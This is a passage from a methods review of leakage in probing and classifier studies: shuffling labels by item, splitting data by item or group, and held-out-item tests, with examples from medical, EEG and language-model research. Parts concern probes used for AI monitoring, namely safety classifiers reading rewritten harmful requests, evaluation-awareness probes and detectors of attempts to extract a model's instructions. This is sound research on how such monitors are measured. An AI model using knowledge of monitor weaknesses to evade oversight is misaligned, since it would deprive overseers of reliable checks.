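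For finger tapping, the shuffled labels again gave high AUROCs, but this time the real diagnoses gave higher ones. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.055 with a subject-wise split. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, the follow-up by Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), also found shuffled distributions well above 0.5 in two other Parkinson's voice datasets. In the mPower data, the shuffled AUROCs fell as the number of people rose from 22 to 240 for voice and from 22 to 290 for tapping.

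These results answer part of Little's objection. Underfitting could explain the low score in a subject-wise split, but not an AUROC of 0.954 with shuffled labels in a record-wise split. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated the kind of data Little had in mind, in which each person's records vary independently around that person's average. With no disease effect in the simulation, the record-wise AUROC was still 0.89, and the p-value of 0.47 gave no evidence that the classifier had detected one.

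Little's concern about underfitting still holds in a weaker form. Chaibub Neto and colleagues concede that the tapping classifier probably underfitted with so few people, and its subject-wise results improved in the larger groups. Their remedy is to recruit more people, which for a probe means adding more prompts.

### Shuffling labels item by item

In the running example, the experimenter shuffles the 200 labels and gives each prompt's new label to both its English version and its translation. The experimenter then trains a probe on the English prompts and tests it on the translations. Testing it on the English training prompts would be useless, because a linear probe can fit any labels there. An AUROC well above 0.5 on the translations shows that the probe recognises items across languages.

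A smaller grid shows why the labels must be shuffled by item. It has four prompts, two harmful and two benign, each in English (E) and in translation (T). The table gives the real labels, one shuffle by item and one shuffle by row.

| Row | Real label | Shuffled by item | Shuffled by row |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| T1 | harmful | harmful | benign |
| E2 | harmful | benign | harmful |
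| T2 | harmful | benign | harmful |
| E3 | benign | harmful | benign |
| T3 | benign | harmful | harmful |
| E4 | benign | benign | benign |
| T4 | benign | benign | benign |

Suppose a probe has no information about harm and gives each translation the label that its English original had in training. With the real labels, it gets all four translations right, for an AUROC of 1. With labels shuffled by item, it again gets all four right, which shows that it relies on item identity. With labels shuffled by row, it predicts harmful, harmful, benign, benign for T1 to T4, but their labels are now benign, harmful, harmful, benign. It gets two of four right, and its AUROC is 0.5.

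The row-wise result is typical of random shuffles. When four "harmful" and four "benign" labels are assigned at random to eight rows, the two versions of an item have the same label with probability 3/7. For the full grid of 400 rows, the probability is 199/399, or almost one half. Recalling the label of the English original is then no better than guessing. A probe that relies entirely on recognition and one that detects harm perfectly both drop to about 0.5, so this result does not distinguish them.

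Shuffling only the training labels fails for a similar reason. Suppose the probe trains on the item-wise labels in the table but the experimenter scores it against the real ones. It predicts harmful, benign, harmful, benign for T1 to T4, whose real labels are harmful, harmful, benign, benign, so it again gets two of four right. The experimenter has to score the test against the shuffled labels too.

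Chaibub Neto and colleagues say the row-wise shuffle tests a different hypothesis, that the classifier detects neither the disease nor the person's identity. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the classifier detects at least one of them, but not which.

Recent probing papers sometimes conclude more from a label shuffle than the test supports. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trains probes to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It shuffles the pairing of samples and labels, obtains AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.52, and concludes that the probes do not memorise specific samples. Shuffling labels across individual samples would give the same AUROCs even if the probes did memorise them. The paper's tests on held-out content are better evidence of whether they do.

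*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether medical answers are correct, using four styles of language such as textbook prose and clinical notes. Shuffling the labels of the textbook training data gives an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for real labels. The drop shows that the score depends on the real labels. The paper takes this as proof that the probe reads correctness and not "spurious structure", but the score of a probe that recalled the labels of familiar questions would also depend on the real labels.

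*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also shuffles only the training labels but claims less for the control. It uses the shuffle to test whether the balance of labels or the fitting procedure alone could produce the score, which is a valid use of the control.

Researchers now use item-wise shuffling on brain recordings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives each participant one shuffled diagnosis and copies it to every segment of that person's recording. According to the paper, such tests do not cover every form of leakage.

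Standard software makes the item-wise shuffle easy to get wrong. By default, the Python function *sklearn.model_selection.permutation_test_score* shuffles labels across all rows. With its "groups" option, it shuffles labels only among rows of the same group. If each item is a group, E1 and T1 exchange identical labels, so nothing changes. The experimenter has to shuffle the 200 item labels separately and then copy each item's new label to its rows.

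### From detection to a score on new items

A high AUROC on shuffled labels shows that a probe recognises items, but it does not show how well the probe scores on unseen items. In the previous section's worked example with 200 prompts, item-wise shuffling gives an AUROC of about 0.90 whether the probe's score on unseen prompts is 0.50 or 0.87.

Subtracting the shuffled AUROC from the real one does not show how well the probe does on unseen prompts. With 50 training prompts and a strong property, both scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that they differ by only 0.004, yet the probe scores 0.73 on unseen prompts.

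Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) ran into this ceiling with real data in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*. They recorded 1,600 grasping movements by 20 children with autism and 20 without. With a record-wise split, their classifier identified the group perfectly, but every shuffled run also scored above 0.5, and the p-value of 0.17 was not evidence that the classifier had learned anything about autism. With a subject-wise split, which tests the classifier on unseen children, accuracy fell to 75% but the p-value was 0.01, showing that the movements did carry information about the group.

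Under an item split, recognising items can no longer help the probe, so shuffling labels by item gives AUROCs that centre on 0.5. Their spread shows how high a score could be by luck. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the standard deviation of a chance AUROC, when no scores tie, as √((n + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)) for n₊ positive and n₋ negative test cases, n in total. For 40 test prompts, half of them harmful, this is 0.092. Counting both versions of each prompt as independent cases gives 80 rows and a standard deviation of 0.065, which is too small if the two versions tend to get similar scores. An AUROC of 0.65 is 2.3 standard deviations above chance when counting rows, but only 1.6 when counting items.

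The procedure also requires every item to have a single label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that it does not apply directly when one person's records have different labels, for instance because a disease worsens, and they suggest restricted shuffles as a possible solution. The same problem arises for a probe that distinguishes originals from translations, since E1 and T1 always have opposite labels. In this case, scikit-learn's "groups" option can be used to swap the two labels within randomly chosen items. If one version of each item is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that recognizes items will then have an AUROC below 0.5 on the shuffled labels.

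## Studies that re-split the same data

Shuffling labels by item can show that a probe recognises items, but not how much of its published score depends on this. A more direct approach is to keep the same activations and type of probe, split the data by item instead of by row, and compare the two scores. In the comparisons below, the difference ranges from 0.001 in AUROC to more than 30 percentage points in accuracy, and the item-split score can be lower or higher. Several of the studies also changed other things, which makes the effect of the split harder to isolate.

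### Preference between two replies

The largest changes come from Kirin's work on human preference. It uses conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which a person chose the better of two final replies. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin calls each pass a loop and averages the activations over tokens, which gives 2,048 numbers per loop.

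Kirin trained two linear probes. One takes the difference between the activations of two replies and predicts which one the person preferred. The other takes a single reply and labels it as chosen or rejected. In the first version of the paper, which used a row split, the first probe's accuracy was 84.5% and the second's was 21.75%, where guessing gives 50%. With 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 other pairs for testing, the accuracies are 61.5% and 54.9%.

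The first score, 84.5%, was raised by mirrored rows: many test rows were exact negatives of training rows, so it was partly a score on the training data. The second score was lowered because 74% of the test replies had a partner with the opposite label in the training set. The probe must have had a strong tendency to give these replies their partner's label. If it got half of the remaining 26% right, it correctly labelled only about 12% of the replies whose partner was in the training set.

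Kirin also changed how the probes handle long inputs and ties, and which loops they read. The table shows these changes separately for the difference probe.

| Split | Loops | Part of long inputs kept | Ties count as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by row | last | no record | no record | 84.5% |
| by pair | all four | start | errors | 56.5% |
| by pair | all four | start | half | 60.6% |
| by pair | all four | end | half | 60.6% |
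| by pair | last | end | half | 61.5% |

The 56.5% comes from the paper's second version, which cut conversations after 384 tokens. The two replies differ only at the end, so this left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs. The scoring rule counted their difference of zero as an error. Giving these ties half credit accounts for the whole rise to 60.6%, and reading only the last loop adds 0.9 points. The single-reply probe's accuracy hardly changed when Kirin fixed the truncation, going from 54.2% to 54.3% on all four loops, because the probe always gets exactly one right when two identical inputs have opposite labels.

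The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, which use the same loop. But the 23-point gap isn't due to the split alone, because the 84.5% came from only 1,000 examples. A probe with 2,048 weights can fit that many examples whatever their labels, so the leak was probably worse than it would have been with 32,000 pairs.

The leak also supported a finding that Kirin has since withdrawn. The first version cited the 63-point gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. But w·(h₁ − h₂) equals w·h₁ − w·h₂, so applying a linear probe to the difference is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. When both corrected probes ranked the same pairs, they scored 61.5% and 60.8%, a gap small enough to be chance.

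*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) needed a similar correction. It predicts whether a related model, Ouro-RLTT, will answer a question correctly. It now splits all data by question, because earlier versions had rows from the same source item on both sides of the split. One probe, which picks the best of several candidate answers, had an accuracy of 0.669 when 195 mathematics items with clashing identifiers were on both sides, and 0.627 without those items, compared with 0.28 for guessing. A new rule for ties explains 0.006 to 0.008 of the drop. Leakage may not explain all of the rest, because removing the items also changed the test set.

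### How a leak misleads the choice of layer

Yen (2026) encountered the below-chance effect in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a study of what models do when a text contradicts their memory. Yen trained probes on NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type. Each of the 426 examples supplied one activation vector with the conflict and one without, for a total of 852 vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

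At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with a split by row and 0.56 with a split by example. The two rows of an example are nearly the same but have opposite labels, as with Kirin's single replies.

Researchers often use held-out scores to choose which layer to probe. A leak can change this choice, because layers differ both in how clearly they represent the property and in how similarly they represent different versions of an item. The table illustrates this by applying the model from the section on recognition to four invented layers with 4,096 activations and 200 training items. The "familiar" columns assume that every test item was in the training set in another version, with either the same label or the opposite one.

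| Layer | Property strength s | Overlap a | New items | Familiar, same label | Familiar, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| B | 2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

On new items, layers A and B are equally good and better than C and D. When the versions of an item share a label, as translations do in the running example, C gets a higher leaky score than B because it preserves more of each item. When the versions have opposite labels, D gets a higher leaky score than A because recognising items lowers A's score more. In both cases, the ranking depends on how recognisable the items are in each layer as well as how well the layer represents the property.

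Scores that count distance from chance in either direction make this worse. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studies of evaluation awareness usually report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. By the same measure, layer 8 in Yen's results would look fairly informative under the row split, where its accuracy is 0.256 from chance, although it is only 0.06 from chance under the split by example.

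In Yen's data, however, splitting by item would not have identified the layer where transfer was strongest. The row split selected layer 20, which also had a higher mean accuracy than layer 28 under the item split (0.88 versus 0.82). Yen then transferred the probe to a related task, telling whether the model had copied an altered year from a biography or restored the true one, and the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. An item split makes scores comparable across layers, but the best layer for one dataset may still be a poor choice for another.

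The layer should be chosen using a split by item within the training data, and the final score should come from items not used to choose it. Kirin sets the size and penalty of the correctness probes this way, using cross-validation grouped by question on only the training and validation questions.

### Questions about the same person or document

Leakage can occur even without two versions of the same question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests methods for detecting false answers on ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists. It compares a random split of the questions with a split by person, keeping the model, layer, preprocessing and classifier fixed. The table gives the AUROC on one subset of the questions for two methods, a small neural network trained on activations and a perturbation-based method.

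| Model | Network, random split | Network, split by person | Perturbation, random split | Perturbation, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |

The network loses 0.14 to 0.19 when it judges questions about new people, while the other method loses at most 0.03. On Mistral, which method scores higher depends on the split. The paper attributes the network's loss to patterns specific to each person. For example, a model that has learned a lot about a scientist probably answers several questions about that scientist correctly, so a network that detects the name can predict success without detecting anything about the answer.

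This is the clearest large effect of the split alone, although the averaging also differs slightly. The random-split figures average six separate test sets, and the grouped figures average three rounds of five-fold cross-validation.

A shared source document had a smaller effect in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial question answering. Its TAT-QA data contain 1,138 questions on 278 documents, or about four per document. Splitting by question instead of by document raised the AUROC by up to 0.03. Questions on the same document share a table or passage but can differ in difficulty, so recognising the document may not help much in predicting whether a particular answer is right.

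### Identical activation vectors

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found a leak in a control experiment that was meant to be uninformative. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly. For the control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty and trained a probe to tell those apart.

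The control probe also scored suspiciously close to 1.0. Zolfaghari compared all pairs of activation vectors and found that some were bit-for-bit identical. Averaging over the tokens of short or formulaic answers can produce such duplicates. When one copy was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could classify the test copy just by matching it to the training copy. Zolfaghari then grouped identical and nearly identical vectors into clusters and kept each cluster on one side of the split.

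The corrected control still reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. Zolfaghari concludes that fine-tuning itself leaves a strong trace in the activations, whatever the data. The duplicates were a flaw in the split, but their effect on the score can't be determined without exact scores from before the correction. Because the control was informative, its high score alone was not evidence of leakage.

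Grouping by question also had little effect on the main probe. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.0192, in Qwen2.5-7B, and by less than 0.007 in most other models.

### Cases where grouping changed little

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe can detect an error that someone has planted in an earlier step of a calculation. Their dataset has 500 base problems and 1,400 traces, which are worked calculations with or without a planted error. The grouped split keeps all traces of a base problem in the same fold. The AUROCs at the layer used for each model are:

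| Model | Row split | Split by base problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.991 | 0.994 |

No score changes by more than 0.003, which is no larger than the standard deviation across folds. Four of the five scores rise slightly, although the accompanying text reports three. The paper's methods section also describes the layer as chosen separately for the grouped analysis, but according to a note to the results, both columns use the best layer under the row split. Because every score is above 0.99, the choice of layer could hardly have changed the conclusion.

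These scores may come from fewer than 500 items. Goel and colleagues report 258 traces for each standard model in their behavioural tests, with three traces per problem, so there were 86 problems. If the probes used the same traces, each test fold held about 17 problems.

The other example uses a text classifier, not a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* trains a classifier on word counts to separate 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The classifier's AUROC was 0.994 when identical prompts could be in different folds and 0.993 when they were kept in the same fold. The 400 prompts included 395 distinct texts, so at most ten prompts had an identical copy and grouping them could hardly have made a difference.

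### What separates large changes from small ones

The share of test rows with a relative in the training set limits how large the effect can be. That share was 74% for Kirin's single replies and at most a few per cent for the word-count classifier. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of a text classifier for AI security, correctly concludes that if no two rows are closely related, the grouped split is just another random split, and comparing the two gives no evidence about leakage.

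Related rows alone do not produce a large change either. In both Yen's data and those of Goel and colleagues, each item appears with and without a planted falsehood, under opposite labels. Yet grouping raised Yen's score by more than 0.3 and barely changed those of Goel and colleagues, probably because the property is harder to read in Yen's case. At Yen's layer 8, the probe scores only 0.56 on new items, so even a moderate effect of recognition can dominate. At the layers Goel and colleagues used, the planted error is so easy to detect that recognition has little influence. In the notation of the model, s² is much larger than a·d/n.

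How reassuring a small change is depends on whether the leak would raise or lower the score. An AUROC near 1 can hide a lot of item recognition when all versions of an item share a label. In the arithmetic data, a clean trace and its corrupted versions have opposite labels, so recognising the problem would mostly have lowered the row-split score. That score could have fallen well below 0.99 but did not, so recognition of base problems is unlikely to explain these scores.

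The size of the leak also depends on the classifier. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, the network and the perturbation method had access to the same related questions, but only the network gained much from them. Hewitt and Liang's small neural network likewise memorised words far better than their linear probe did. If a comparison of splits shows no leak for one probe, there may still be a leak for a more flexible one.

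### What counts as one item

An item split needs a grouping key, an identifier that marks which rows belong together. In the running example, the key is the prompt number, which E1 and T1 share. Other datasets have several possible keys, and one that is too narrow can put related rows on both sides of the split.

| Grouping key | Rows it keeps together | What can still cross the split |
|---|---|---|
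| Exact text | identical prompts | translations and rewordings |
| Near-duplicate cluster | prompts or activations above a chosen similarity | versions that look different |
| Base problem | all versions of one problem | other problems from the same template |
| Template | all problems with the same structure | shared topics or sources |
| Source document or person | all questions about that source | other sources with similar content |

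Twelve template functions generated all 500 arithmetic problems by filling in different numbers, so problems with the same wording and structure can be on both sides of a split by base problem. Only a split by template would rule out memorised template structure, although Goel and colleagues write that the split by base problem does so. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) uses broader groups to split a benchmark for AI tutors. The benchmark has 3,240 test cases in 360 families, and each family stays on one side of the split because its variants share the same core idea.

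The grouping key should cover anything related rows share that could predict the label but won't be available to the probe in use. If a harm probe will face requests it has never seen, a translation of a training prompt belongs in the same group as that prompt. Ten rewordings of the same burglary request also belong in one group, even if the dataset lists them as ten prompts. If the probe will only monitor requests from a fixed set of templates, holding out whole templates makes the test harder than necessary.

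*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) splits each of its text collections by the unit that links the rows, such as a prompt, a code repository, a court or a magazine. It uses a hash of the unit's identifier to assign each unit to a side of the split, so units stay on the same side when the dataset grows. With a random shuffle, they could move to the other side even if the seed were fixed.

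Rows can be related in more than one way. If prompt 1 shares its text with prompt 2, and prompt 2 shares its source with prompt 3, all three have to be on the same side of the train/test split. *Gate AI* handles this by merging groups whenever rows share either of two keys. A long chain of such links can merge most of a dataset into one group, leaving little to test on.

Broad grouping keys also leave few groups in each test fold. Twelve templates split into five folds, for example, leave two or three per test fold, so the score depends heavily on which ones they are. Folds may also differ in their share of harmful prompts. *Gate AI* first measured leakage with a grouped split that ignored the labels, and found that the gap reflected both leakage and this imbalance. The paper then switched to a split that keeps groups together and balances the labels across folds as evenly as possible.

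Whatever key is used to split the data, Kirin recommends confirming that no unit appears on both sides of the split. This check depends on reliable identifiers. In Kirin's later paper, identifiers clashed because they were built from row numbers, which repeated across the subjects of a mathematics dataset. Comparing activation vectors, as Zolfaghari did, catches duplicates regardless of their identifiers, but it would miss a translation whose vector is similar but not identical.

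### What re-splitting cannot show

A probe may score lower under an item split because it can no longer recognise items from training, or because the test items are harder, as Little objected in the dispute over medical classifiers. Re-splitting alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but shuffling the labels by item under the original row split can show whether the probe recognises items.

A score that stays the same on held-out items doesn't establish that the probe detects the intended property. Kirin's probe predicts from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning whether an answer will be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758 on unseen questions. But on 1,164 further questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe did, so the probe may partly have detected how difficult the question was. Kirin therefore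 compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty the same. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs.

A correct split does not always remove differences in presentation. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a probe on captions scored 0.996 before the two classes were given the same formatting and 0.730 afterwards. The score of Zolfaghari's honesty probe barely changed when the data were grouped by question, but it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The models in the paraphrase test may have had slightly different fine-tuning settings, which weakens the comparison, but the drop is much larger than any caused by grouping.

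Splitting by item also does not guarantee that an uninformative probe will score at the nominal chance level. Kirin split the data by question and trained four ranking probes on shuffled labels, yet they picked the best candidate 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. In Yen's transfer test, the AUROCs of most random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 at layer 28. Candidates and claims can differ so systematically that an arbitrary direction separates them, even without any memorized training items.

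These studies are limited evidence of how common leakage is. Kirin, Yen and Zolfaghari each worked alone, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* also has a single author, and most of the work is available only as preprints, without evidence of peer review. Kirin's two papers use the same family of models, and Yen lost the intermediate files of an earlier run and had to regenerate the data. Kirin and Yen discovered the large effects because they found errors in their own earlier analyses, whereas Goel and colleagues ran the grouped split as a robustness check. Researchers are more likely to report a re-split when it exposes an error or confirms a result, so these cases show how large the effect can be but don't establish its typical size.

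## Experiments that hold out the item as well as the condition

To hold out both the condition and the item, the experimenter trains a probe on the English versions of some prompts and tests it on translations of different prompts. The experimenter can also test the same probe on translations of its training prompts. The difference between the two scores directly measures item memory.

### The procedure step by step

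Zhang and colleagues specify such a test for transferred probes. In the running example, it has seven steps:

1. Shuffle the 100 harmful prompts and split them in half. Do the same, separately, with the 100 benign prompts. The training half and the test half each contain 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts.
2. Train a probe on the English versions of the training half.
3. Without retraining, score the probe on the translations of the test half. This AUROC is the held-out score.
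4. Score the same probe on the translations of the training half. This AUROC is the seen score.
5. Subtract the held-out score from the seen score to get item memory.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with new random halves, for example 200 times, and average the results.
7. Recompute every control in the same way, with the same number of training prompts.

| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Training half | train the probe | seen score |
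| Test half | not needed | held-out score |

Both scores use the same weights, language and number of test prompts. Over many repeats, each prompt appears in each half about equally often, so differences in difficulty between the halves average out.

The size of the training half matters. The table below applies the model from the section on recognition, with 4,096 activations, s = 2 and a = 0.2. The last row assumes that the experimenter has extra prompts for the test.

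| Training prompts | Held-out score | Seen score | Item memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 160 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Splitting the prompts in half therefore overstates the leak in a probe trained on all 200. Training on 160 prompts and rotating through five test sets of 40 gives a closer estimate, but the smaller test sets give noisier scores. A figure for item memory is hard to interpret without the number of training prompts.

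Repeating the split removes only some of the chance variation in the score. With 50 harmful and 50 benign test prompts, the formula for chance AUROCs from the section on label shuffling gives a standard deviation of 0.058 for a single split. Averaging over 200 splits reduces this variation, but all the splits reuse the same 200 prompts, and another 200 prompts might have given a different average. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call the range of scores across their splits a spread rather than a confidence interval.

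Step 1 needs to change if the prompts come in related pairs. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used matches each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, but they split the two classes independently. About half of the test prompts therefore have a counterpart with the opposite label in the training half. A probe trained on a request for help with a burglary, for example, would score a question about protecting a home from burglars as more harmful. Keeping each pair in one half would probably raise the held-out score somewhat and lower item memory.

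### Probes on two safety classifiers

Zhang and colleagues probed Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two openly available models that label requests as safe or unsafe. They presented their 200 requests in plain text and in 19 rewritten forms. For every prompt they recorded activations at 32 layers and two token positions, giving 64 places to fit a probe. At each place they fitted a logistic regression to all 200 plain prompts and applied it to the rewritten ones. For each rewriting, they reported the highest of the 64 AUROCs.

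A permutation test checked whether the highest of the 64 AUROCs could be due to chance. It shuffled the labels of the rewritten prompts 200 times and recorded the highest AUROC each time. A stricter version shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. A probe that had only memorized the labels of familiar prompts would still pass this test, because its predictions would match the real labels and not the shuffled ones.

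When the probe scored rewritten versions of unseen prompts, all the reported AUROCs fell, the highest from 0.985 to 0.845. The 0.985 was already suspicious because it exceeded the probe's cross-validated score of 0.935 on plain text.

Item memory was between 0.147 and 0.238 in seven combinations of a classifier and a light rewriting. The highest-scoring case is one of these seven, so its seen score with half the training prompts must have been at least 0.845 + 0.147 = 0.992, slightly more than the 0.985 of the probe trained on all of them. The model predicts a small rise like this with fewer training prompts.

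Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the difference between 0.845 and 0.992 understates the effect. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variances, as in the model, then √2·m/σ, which grows with the distance between the class means, is about 1.0 for an AUROC of 0.845 and about 2.4 for 0.992. By this measure, recognition accounted for more than half of the separation between harmful and benign prompts when the prompts had been seen.

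These values are also much larger than the few hundredths estimated in the section on recognition for activations with 10 to 70 effective dimensions. That estimate assumed a difference-of-means probe, 200 training items and an overlap of 0.2. Lightly rewriting a prompt probably preserves far more of its item vector, and logistic regression can recognise more items than a difference of means. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

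Recognition also affected verdicts on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues count a harmful prompt as read if the probe scores it higher than 75% of the benign prompts in the same condition. The probe trained on all prompts read 94% to 99% of the harmful ones in four of the cases they studied. On unseen prompts, the range was 63% to 79% across those four cases and two others. They also tracked a count that combines the probe's reading with the classifier's own verdict, and item memory explained 97% to 123% of the fall in that count. A value above 100% means that the smaller training set alone would have raised the count slightly.

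The test prompts had some influence on the probe. The held-out scores come from the layer and position that scored best among 64 combinations, apparently when the probe was trained on all prompts. This could raise the held-out score, because the test prompts helped choose the combination, or lower it, because a leaky score can favour the wrong layer. Choosing the layer and position separately within each training half would avoid both problems.

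### Why a floor from unreadable rewritings misses recognition

Before holding out items, Zhang and colleagues had a control meant to catch misleading probe scores. They asked the base models, the general language models from which the safety classifiers derive, to write out the rewritten prompts in plain text. One base model never succeeded on 12 of the 19 rewritings, and the other never succeeded on 14. If the safety classifiers cannot decode these rewritings either, a transferred probe's AUROC on them cannot come from the content of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues set a floor at the mean of these AUROCs plus two standard deviations and do not count results below it.

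Such a floor can catch cues that survive every rewriting, such as length. The harmful prompts average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8, and ranking prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. But a rewriting that the model cannot read also destroys most of what would make a prompt recognisable. Item memory was only −0.011 to 0.048 on the rewritings used for the floor, so the floor allowed for very little recognition, even though there was a great deal in the results it was used to screen.

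The model from the section on recognition shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the experimenter translates the 200 prompts into one language that the language model knows and several that it does not, and the activations contain no information about harm in any language. In the unknown languages, a is 0 and the AUROCs scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, which puts the floor at 0.58. In the known language, a is 0.2 and the AUROC is 0.90, well above the floor, even though the probe detects no harm. If the experimenter holds out the items in every language, the AUROC in the known language also falls to 0.50.

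In the actual data, recomputing the floors on unseen prompts changed one by 0.003 and the other by 0.020, while the results screened against them fell by 0.04 to 0.20. All but one of the results that Zhang and colleagues would otherwise have reported still exceeded the new floors. The exception had a held-out AUROC of 0.706, against a floor of 0.707, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits. They now report that case as unmeasured, because a failed measurement does not show that the classifier cannot read the rewriting.

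A control for recognition has to keep the items as identifiable as they are in the tested condition, so adding more unreadable rewritings to the control set would not have helped. Shuffling the labels by item within the tested condition would meet this requirement.

### Transfer between two language varieties

Fine-tuned classifiers can recognise items too. Ebika (2026), in *CamSpokenNLI*, built a dataset of 114 everyday scenarios in two language varieties from Cameroon, Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, which mixes French, English, Pidgin and local languages. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the first sentence is that the power in a neighbourhood has been off for two days, and the second, which follows from it, is that the neighbourhood has no electricity. Each scenario has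 the same label in both varieties.

The classifier is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model. Training changes the model's own weights, so the classifier is not a probe. Ebika divided the scenarios into five folds and used the same folds for both varieties. In the clean test, the classifier was trained on one variety's items from four folds and tested on the other variety's items from the fifth. For comparison, Ebika introduced a deliberate leak by training on all 114 items in one variety and testing on their 114 counterparts in the other. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

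| Direction | Unseen scenarios | Counterparts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pidgin to Camfranglais | 40.1% | 63.7% |
| Camfranglais to Pidgin | 45.6% | 60.5% |

The figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The leak raised accuracy in every pair of runs, but the gain varied from 5 to 31 additional correct answers out of 114. A single accuracy on so few items has a 95% interval of about ±9 points, and the three runs share the same items, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

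The two designs also differ in training size, with 91 or 92 items in the clean test and 114 in the leaky one, so Ebika does not attribute the whole gain to leakage. It seems unlikely that 22 or 23 more examples could add 24 points to a classifier that is barely better than chance, but the study has no run that rules this out. Step 4 of the procedure would have provided one with little extra work. Each model from the clean test could have judged the counterparts of its own 91 or 92 training items, which would have kept the training size constant.

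A search for repeated text would have found little in this dataset. The first sentences of two counterparts share only about 8% of their words on average, because Ebika wrote the Camfranglais sentences afresh rather than translating them word for word. If recognition does explain most of the gain, it relied on shared meaning or a few shared words.

A classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 44.2% and 48.8% in the same test, slightly more than the one that saw both, so the clean scores are not evidence of reasoning about the two sentences either.

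### Categories without meaning

Scoring one trained classifier on both familiar and new items has a precedent in research on brain recordings. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, re-examined a public dataset in which ten people looked at 72 images, 12 from each of six categories such as human faces and inanimate objects. Electrodes on the scalp recorded each person's response to every image 72 times. Of 19 papers that tried to predict the category from these recordings, 18 had responses to the same images in both the training and the test set.

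Kilgallen and colleagues trained classifiers in 12 rounds. In each round, they withheld all responses to six images, one per category, and a small share of the responses to the other 66. They trained the classifier on the remaining responses and tested it on both withheld sets. Logistic regression correctly identified the category for 43.8% of the withheld responses to familiar images and 38.1% of those to new images, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Across 14 classifiers, the gap in accuracy between familiar and new images ranged from 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

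Kilgallen and colleagues invented 12 "pseudocategories" to test whether the same recordings could support a claim about something that does not exist. Each contains six images, one from each real category, so nothing sets one pseudocategory apart from another. A classifier can learn which images belong to which pseudocategory, but it can only guess where a new image belongs, and guessing is right about 8.3% of the time. The best classifier reached 19.5% accuracy on familiar images and 8.5% on new ones, and logistic regression reached 14.7% and 8.3%. Thirteen of the 14 classifiers scored significantly above chance on familiar images, and none did on new images.

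In the running example, the experimenter would divide the prompts into two arbitrary groups, each half harmful and half benign, and train a probe to tell the groups apart. This is a label shuffle by item that also balances harm across the groups. If the groups are balanced in both the training half and the test half, a probe that detects only harm scores 0.5, without the small upward shift that random shuffles can produce.

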